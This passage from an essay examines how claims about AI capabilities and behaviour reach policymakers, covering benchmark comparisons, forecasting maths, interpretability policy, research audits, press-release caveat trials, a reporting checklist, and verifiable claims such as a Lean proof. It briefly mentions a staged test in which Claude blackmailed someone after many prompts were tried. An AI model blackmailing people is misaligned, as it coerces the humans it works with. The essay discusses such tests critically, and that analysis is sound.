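The results behind that figure vary a lot. When Anthropic asked models to speed up the training of another AI model, the updated R1 achieved a median improvement of 8.5%, compared with 26.25% for Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was released seven months earlier. On this task, then, the gap was longer than six months. On the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons, R1 beat Anthropic's newest models. Clark argued that such tests should stay private so that developers can't train for them, which is reasonable, but it means that Congress received a company's estimate of its competitor and had no way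 to check it.

People also use trends in capability to forecast when AI will reach a given level of ability. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, told a House Oversight hearing in September 2025 that "current trend lines suggest" the inventor Ray Kurzweil was "dead on" in predicting human-level AI by 2029 (Defense One, 2025). Kurzweil made that prediction more than two decades earlier, before these trend lines existed, and Hammond used them to support it.

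A date like this depends on choices that a listener can't hear. Suppose someone uses METR's 50% time horizons. If the current horizon is h hours and doubles every D months, the number of months until it reaches H hours is

months = D × log₂(H / h)

At the time of the hearing, the longest public time horizon was about three hours. If human level means a horizon of one working month (167 hours), AI would reach it in August 2027 with a doubling time of four months and in February 2029 with seven months. If it means a working year (2,000 hours), the dates are November 2028 and March 2031. The year 2029 falls within this range, but so do several others, and all four dates depend on the assumption that a 50% success rate on software tasks of that length amounts to human-level AI.

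A company's own account of its results can enter the official record directly. The transcript of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Shaping Tomorrow* shows that Representative Burlison submitted a Google article about AlphaEvolve, Google's AI agent for designing algorithms.

### What official support for interpretability assumes

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, led by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

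Researchers had asked for this kind of support. In Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission for the plan, a group of academics called AI systems black boxes and wrote that many ambitious applications could not be built as a result. They made this argument under the heading "Interpretability is the Key to AI Leadership". They have a professional interest in the funding, but others with less to gain from it had said much the same. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that for decades people had thought it impossible to see inside the box, and credited Olah with one of the first systematic attempts. In its recommendations for the plan, a16z praised open-source models for "providing transparency". Anyone can inspect these models' parameters, but doing so does not reveal why a model gave a particular answer.

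The drafters assume that a better understanding of models will make them predictable enough for high-stakes work. So far, methods for understanding models have mostly explained errors that somebody had already noticed. In 2024, people found that chatbots called 9.11 bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce looked inside a small Llama model and saw strong activity at points associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but noted that the same repair in an ordinary five-line program would have been trivial. A military commander would need to know about such an error before it mattered, and the demonstration doesn't provide that warning. The plan recommended research and did not claim results, so it avoided the mistake in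 the letter to Biden.

Some official and campaigning texts instead understate how well AI systems can be understood. A British parliamentary report, *Governance of AI*, warned that the reasoning behind some systems' recommendations "may be strictly unknowable". That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since researchers have traced the steps behind some individual answers. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability would have to improve 50- to 5,000-fold before it could deal with AI's most serious problems. They also claim that researchers have achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding engineers had of the chess computer Deep Blue, but admit that this figure does not come from any calculation.

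### Research on AI in government

Officials also rely on academic studies of how governments use AI. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, checked 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025 to see whether their conclusions matched the systems they studied. They sorted systems into five types:

- hand-coded systems, which follow rules that people wrote;
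- glass-box systems, which learn from data but remain readable;
- black-box systems, which learn from data and are not readable, such as many risk scores;
- general-purpose systems, such as language models;
- agentic systems, which act on their own over many steps.

A citizen refused a benefit because of a black-box score may never learn why, whereas they could ask which rule was applied if the decision followed written rules.

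In 41% of the papers, at least one conclusion went beyond the evidence in a way that mattered for the claim. In 31%, the researchers motivated the work with one type of system and studied another. A paper might, for example, open with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then examine a calculator that applies fixed rules. In 55%, readers could not tell which type the researchers had studied. None of these rates changed noticeably over the seven years.

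Rystrøm and colleagues counted a single faulty statement against a whole paper, which raises their rates. Their checking procedure lowers the rates, because a second person could remove a flag but not add one, and removed 20 of 148. They did not measure how often two coders working independently agreed. Their figure for broad conclusions is lower than the 52.5% that Gringras and Salahshoor found in abstracts about language models, but the two audits covered different fields and used different definitions.

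The gap between research and current policy questions may be a bigger problem than the wording. Only 11 of the 91 papers clearly studied general-purpose systems, and none studied agents, partly because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. An official who wants to know whether an AI agent should handle benefit claims will find mostly research on risk scores, often labelled "AI". Rystrøm and colleagues did not trace any of the papers into a law or regulation, so their results show what officials may be reading but not how officials used it.

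### Capability claims and real incidents in 2026

By 2026 lawmakers had more than staged tests to consider, because AI agents had broken into real companies' systems and Anthropic was describing its Mythos model as too capable for general release. A news story republished by Rep. Min's office describes a quiet gathering where many lawmakers worried about that description and about the model's apparent ability to get past the defences of banks and government agencies. Burlison made a comparison with *Star Trek* there and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. He and the worried lawmakers all assumed that the technology is very powerful, but their reactions point towards different policies.

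Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that on 12 June that year the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This decision is much more likely to have resulted from claims about capability than anything in the 2025 hearings, but the order of events doesn't show which claim mattered. Officials might have responded to Anthropic's descriptions, government tests, incidents, rivalry with China, or several of these together.

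Such a decision can also affect much more than the model concerned. In a post quoted in Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, Joshua Achiam worried that the dispute could make it normal for people to prove their citizenship electronically before using software.

### Mistakes in both directions

The Lords committee used the history of the car to illustrate two possible mistakes, regulating too early and regulating too late. The Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle waving a flag, which soon looked absurd. Seat belts date from 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983.

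If the committee had believed Andreessen Horowitz, it would have lost one of its reasons for caution about using language models in critical infrastructure. A claim that AI can't do something can also remove a reason for caution, and it can go out of date while officials are still relying on it. In early 2024, the committee wrote that language models "struggle with multi-step tasks". This was fair then, but by November 2026 the best models could finish some software tasks that take a person a week. An official who still relied on the 2024 description would see little need for rules about agents that act alone for long periods.

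Rules can also rest on exaggerated claims about what researchers know how to do. Krishnamoorthi said his bill would require highly capable AI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. The blogger thezvi agrees with the aim but points out that nobody knows how to ensure either. A company could satisfy such a law only by producing evidence that current methods can't supply, or by persuading a regulator to accept weaker evidence.

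Mark Beall, another witness at the June 2025 hearing, argued that too little regulation now could lead to too much later. He said lax early treatment of nuclear energy may have contributed to an accident, and that the reaction was so severe that the country lost access to the technology. Clark similarly predicted that an AI accident in the absence of federal rules would bring "extreme overregulation". Both men were arguing for moderate federal rules, which would apply to Clark's company. Their argument assumes only that a serious accident is possible, so it doesn't depend on the blackmail test.

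## What reduces exaggeration, and at what cost

Most proposed remedies for exaggeration target the people who write papers, announcements and news reports, because witnesses and lobbyists will keep choosing the findings that suit them. Tests in health news suggest that careful claims lose fewer readers than many writers assume when they object to such remedies.

### Changing the wording of announcements

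*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 312 press releases on health research. Nine British press offices, at journals, universities and funding bodies, sent the releases to the team just before publication, and the team assigned each one to one of four groups. In the first group, the team suggested wording that matched the headline and main claim to the evidence. For example, a release could say that wine "increases" the risk of cancer if the study was an experiment, but would say "may increase" if researchers had only observed people. In the second group, the team inserted a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both changes, and a control group got an irrelevant one, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could reject any suggestion. The team then coded 2,257 resulting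 news items.

| Outcome | Groups with the suggestion / without it | Releases that contained the wording / did not |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claim in the story matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| Story said whether the study could show cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |
| Release with matched claims got any coverage | 55% / 55% | 58–60% in both |
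| Release with a statement about cause got any coverage | 53% / 56% | 66% / 52% |

The middle column compares groups that differ only by chance, so it is the better evidence of cause. Its only statistically significant difference is a small one for headlines, in the group that got both changes. The comparison was weak because the press offices had already become more careful. Over 30% of their draft releases on observational studies contained an explicit caveat, up from under 10% before the trial. The offices also accepted only 41% of the suggested headline changes and 59% of the suggested statements about cause, so the groups ended up with similar releases.

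The right-hand column compares releases by what they actually contained. The differences are much larger, but they are correlations, and an office that words its releases carefully may differ in other ways. The figures for statements about cause are the most convincing because, although journalists might soften a headline unprompted, almost none explained what a study could not show unless the release did.

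Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested 758 people online in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. In one experiment, people read shortened press releases that ended with no caveat, a general one ("the scientists emphasize the need for more research") or a more specific one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the general caveat lowered readers' estimates of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points and the specific one by 19. Ratings of interest changed by less than half a point. In a later experiment, the choice of topic shifted interest by ten points, which shows that the scale could detect differences in interest.

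The team also asked 29 journalism students, working in a mock newsroom, to choose press releases worth covering. Caveats made no detectable difference to their choices. Of the 323 reasons the students gave for their decisions on releases with caveats, only 17 concerned the caveat or the need for more research. A working editor under pressure might choose differently than the students did.

The team also found that readers thought the researchers less confident, by about six points, even when a story's "caveat" placed no limit on the findings, such as the fact that testosterone also increased activity in a part of the brain. This is a little worrying, because it means a writer can appear careful without telling readers anything useful. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* similarly criticizes stock phrases such as "a single study showed", which can still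 project too much certainty.

### The cost in shares and trust

Uncertain wording seems to reduce sharing on social media. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used a program to rate the uncertainty of 2.16 million Twitter posts about research on a seven-point scale. When a post was one point more uncertain than the same user's average, other users shared it 10% less. Most posts differed from that average by much less than a point, and a typical difference was associated with about 4% less sharing.

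They then had ChatGPT rewrite ten posts in a certain and an uncertain version and showed them to 292 people. Participants were less willing to share the uncertain versions (by 0.22 standard deviations) and trusted them less (by 0.39). But the two versions differed more than the wordings writers usually choose between. In one pair, the certain version said a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic works, and the uncertain one said it "suggests" that the probiotic "might potentially" work. Few honest writers would use the certain version, so part of the difference in trust and willingness to share may be a gain from exaggerating.

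Both sets of results can be right. Bott's team put the doubt in a separate sentence after a clear story, while the posts in the sharing study put it in the main claim. Stavrova and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which expressing uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when the writer used words such as "might" rather than a numerical range. If this also holds for AI, a journalist could report METR's confidence interval for a time horizon with little loss of trust.

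None of these studies used AI announcements. Adams and colleagues expect their result to apply to other kinds of evidence, because journalists seemed to respond to how confident a claim sounded, whatever the study's design. The J-space coverage fits this. Some reports repeated the blog post's caveat about consciousness, but none of the reports compared earlier mentioned the failed swaps, which the post left out. The finding about coverage may apply less well to AI, because AI companies post their results directly to the social networks where hedged claims spread less.

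Many AI overclaims could also be corrected without hedging. Changing "AI" to "Claude Opus 4", or "96% of scenarios" to "96% of runs of one scenario", narrows a claim without making it sound less certain. These experiments varied how much doubt was expressed, not how broad the claims were, so the downsides of this kind of correction are unknown.

### A checklist for evaluations

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a reporting checklist with 13 items in four groups. The items cover details that authors should report because they are lost when a test of one model becomes a claim about AI. As an invented example, suppose researchers test a model called Lumen Mini on 100 contracts, each with one risky clause, and it misses 45 of the clauses. A newspaper then reports that "AI can't read contracts". The table shows how each group of items would change that sentence.

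| Group | What authors must report | The sentence after adding this |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1. exact model version; 2. provider and means of access; 3. dates of testing | "Lumen Mini 3.1, which we accessed through its developer's programming interface in March, missed 45 of 100 risky clauses." |
| Standing | 4. the model's place in its family and why the authors chose it; 5. whether the claim concerns the best AI, the AI people commonly use or only this class of model; 6. what they compared it with | "Lumen Mini 3.1, the cheapest model in its family, missed 45 of 100 risky clauses in March. Two junior lawyers missed 20." |
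| Settings | 7. reasoning on or off; 8. amount of reasoning; 9. tools and search; 10. surrounding software and number of turns; 11. prompts | "With reasoning off, no tools and one plain prompt, Lumen Mini 3.1 missed 45 of 100." |
| Interpretation | 12. sampling settings and number of runs; 13. whether the conclusion fits the evidence, with caveats suited to a positive or negative result | "It did so in a single run, and we did not test larger models or other settings." |

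A newspaper doesn't have room for all of these details, and doesn't need them. The headline can still be "Cheap AI model misses almost half of risky contract clauses," and the first sentence of the story can add that the model's reasoning was turned off. The same details would also correct an exaggerated claim of success. If Lumen Mini had beaten the lawyers, readers would still need to know how many lawyers there were and what they were allowed to look up.

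Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that omit the exact model version, the kind of claim or the reasoning setting. They estimate that reporting all three takes about two sentences. Their separate specification uses a different rule, based on the version and the date of testing, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The larger cost is access to the best models. They warn that if funders don't pay for it, testing those models may be left to a few rich laboratories with close ties to industry.

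They haven't measured whether the checklist changes what authors or journalists write, and they plan to repeat their audit in 2028. The checklist also fits tests of capability better than tests of behaviour. A team could fill in all 13 items for the blackmail test without mentioning that it had tried hundreds of prompts before Claude blackmailed anyone.

### Publishing outside comment with a paper

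Anthropic's decision to publish three expert commentaries with the J-space paper improved the paper, since some objections led to new experiments. Dehaene and Naccache put the passages about later findings in a different typeface, so readers can see which of their doubts Anthropic tried to answer. Journals rarely show readers this much of the review process.

The experts Anthropic picked had early drafts, while other critics had to start on the day of publication. Erik Hoel complains in The Intrinsic Perspective that the paper is too big for a commentator like him to address in full in good time. News reports appear within hours or days, when the best-informed outside opinions come from people the company picked. To Anthropic's credit, those opinions included real criticism, but another company could choose more agreeable experts.

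The commentaries seem to have had little effect on the headlines. None of the six J-space headlines compared earlier names an outside expert, though the articles may quote one. In the newsletter piece *Mind the J-Space*, Ojha did discuss the commentaries, found them more interesting than the press reactions, and predicted that the public conversation would go straight to whether Claude has a mind.

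Outside comment may also persuade readers less than an admission by the researchers themselves. SciCommBites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* describes an experiment by Ratcliffe and Wicke in which people read versions of a news article that attributed doubts about a discovery to different sources. Readers found the news significantly more credible only when scientists who had worked on the study disclosed its limits. Outside comment still helps find errors, but companies should put the main caveats in their own announcements.

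### Advice to researchers and journalists

In *NLP Meets the World*, Shomir Wilson advises researchers in natural language processing to explain what they mean by words such as "reason" and "predict", use plainer terms where they exist, and describe the test behind a claim. He would still tolerate everyday metaphors, since people already apply mental terms to objects as simple as lamps and umbrellas. He suggests that researchers acknowledge that this shorthand is natural, then explain the technology's limits.

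AIhub's *How to avoid hype when promoting your AI research* (2021) is stricter. One of its ten tips is to avoid anthropomorphism unless the research is about people. Following that tip would rule out "functional emotions" and most of the wording in Anthropic's announcements about Claude's thoughts, along with the predictions that a word such as "desperation" makes possible. Wilson's approach keeps the useful word but relies on people repeating the definition when they retell the finding, which they often don't. A reasonable compromise is to use mental words in the explanation and keep them out of titles and headlines, which circulate without it.

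The other AIhub tips are easier to follow. They include avoiding "first" and "best" without context, stating the computing cost, saying whether other researchers have confirmed the result, disclosing who funded the work, and not illustrating it with science-fiction robots. Wilson suggests talking about older successes, such as spam filters and searchable scans of old books, to show that research takes time to become useful. When a project has done harm, he wants researchers to say what its authors should have done differently.

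Science Media Centre Spain's *How to spot hype in a scientific field* addresses journalists, who, unlike researchers, can look for financial interests and call independent experts. It also asks them to compare a field's past promises with its results, and warns that too much scepticism can lead them to reject real progress. Many of its questions about individual papers come from medicine, such as whether a study used people or mice. For AI, a journalist would do better to ask which model the researchers tested, with what settings, and how many prompts they tried before getting the result.

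Some evidence suggests that drawing attention to exaggeration reduces it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared press releases from the six months after the well-known 2014 study of exaggeration with those from the same months a year earlier. The share that turned a correlation into a cause fell from 28% in 2014 to 13%. The rate in 2011 was 19%, however, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high. Exaggeration in the news fell from 30% to 20%, which could be chance but is close to the fall expected from the change in press releases. Press officers can't remove all the exaggeration, because about 40% of the journal articles on correlational studies already contained causal claims.

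### Automatic detection

Software could in principle compare far more announcements with their papers than people can. As in Wright's approach, a program first matches passages about the same finding. For causal claims, it can give each passage a strength s, from 0 for no relationship through 1 for a correlation and 2 for a possible cause to 3 for a definite cause, and then calculate

change = s(press release) − s(paper)

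If the paper says wine "is associated with" cancer and the release says wine "causes" it, the change is +2. A negative number means the release plays the finding down. Programs learn the scale from the few examples that people have labelled.

People still need to check the results. When Stavrova and colleagues compared their program's uncertainty scores for 100 posts with people's ratings, the correlation was only 0.42. Comparisons of this kind find changes in both directions. An analysis by the computer scientist David Jurgens and a colleague, described by the journalism institute Poynter, suggests that journalists often make findings sound less certain, for example by using "roughly" instead of an exact number. Jurgens thinks they may prefer to be cautious.

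A detector for causal claims would miss many of the changes common in AI news, such as "Claude" becoming "AI". Like the Cardiff team's method, it would miss exaggeration already in the paper. A program for AI claims would also need to compare the model, task and conditions in each text.

### Claims that outsiders can check

Some claims are easy to correct because anyone with the right knowledge can test them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that solved them. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and the correction took days at most.

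The Riemann hypothesis was a much bigger claim, and mathematicians settled it almost as fast. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how prime numbers are distributed:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. People have to check only that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks, and also confirmed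 a later version of 76,000 lines.

A proof checker would not have caught the Erdős mistake, which was to claim that nobody had published the solutions GPT-5 found. The solutions themselves may all have been correct. Lean also can't establish how much of the Riemann proof Claude found. The public depends on Alpöge for that, and he says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. It is therefore better established that the Riemann hypothesis is true than that AI proved it, though his account and the length of the proof leave little doubt that Claude did much of the work.

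Claims about a model's inner workings are harder to check than either. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but the J-space commentators disagree about how much a "global workspace" has to include. Someone has to judge whether the prompts were typical and the controls adequate, so no program can accept or reject the evidence. Only Anthropic and people it gives access to can repeat the experiments on Claude, because the company keeps the model's parameters private. Publishing them would let anyone copy the product or remove its safety training.

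Anthropic released code for its main methods and worked with Neuronpedia on a public demonstration that uses open models. Outsiders can use these to look for mistakes in the method and to test the title's claim about language models in general, as they did with the three zones of layers. But an experiment on an open model can't settle what happens inside Claude, and a failed one, like the poetry test on Qwen, may have several explanations.
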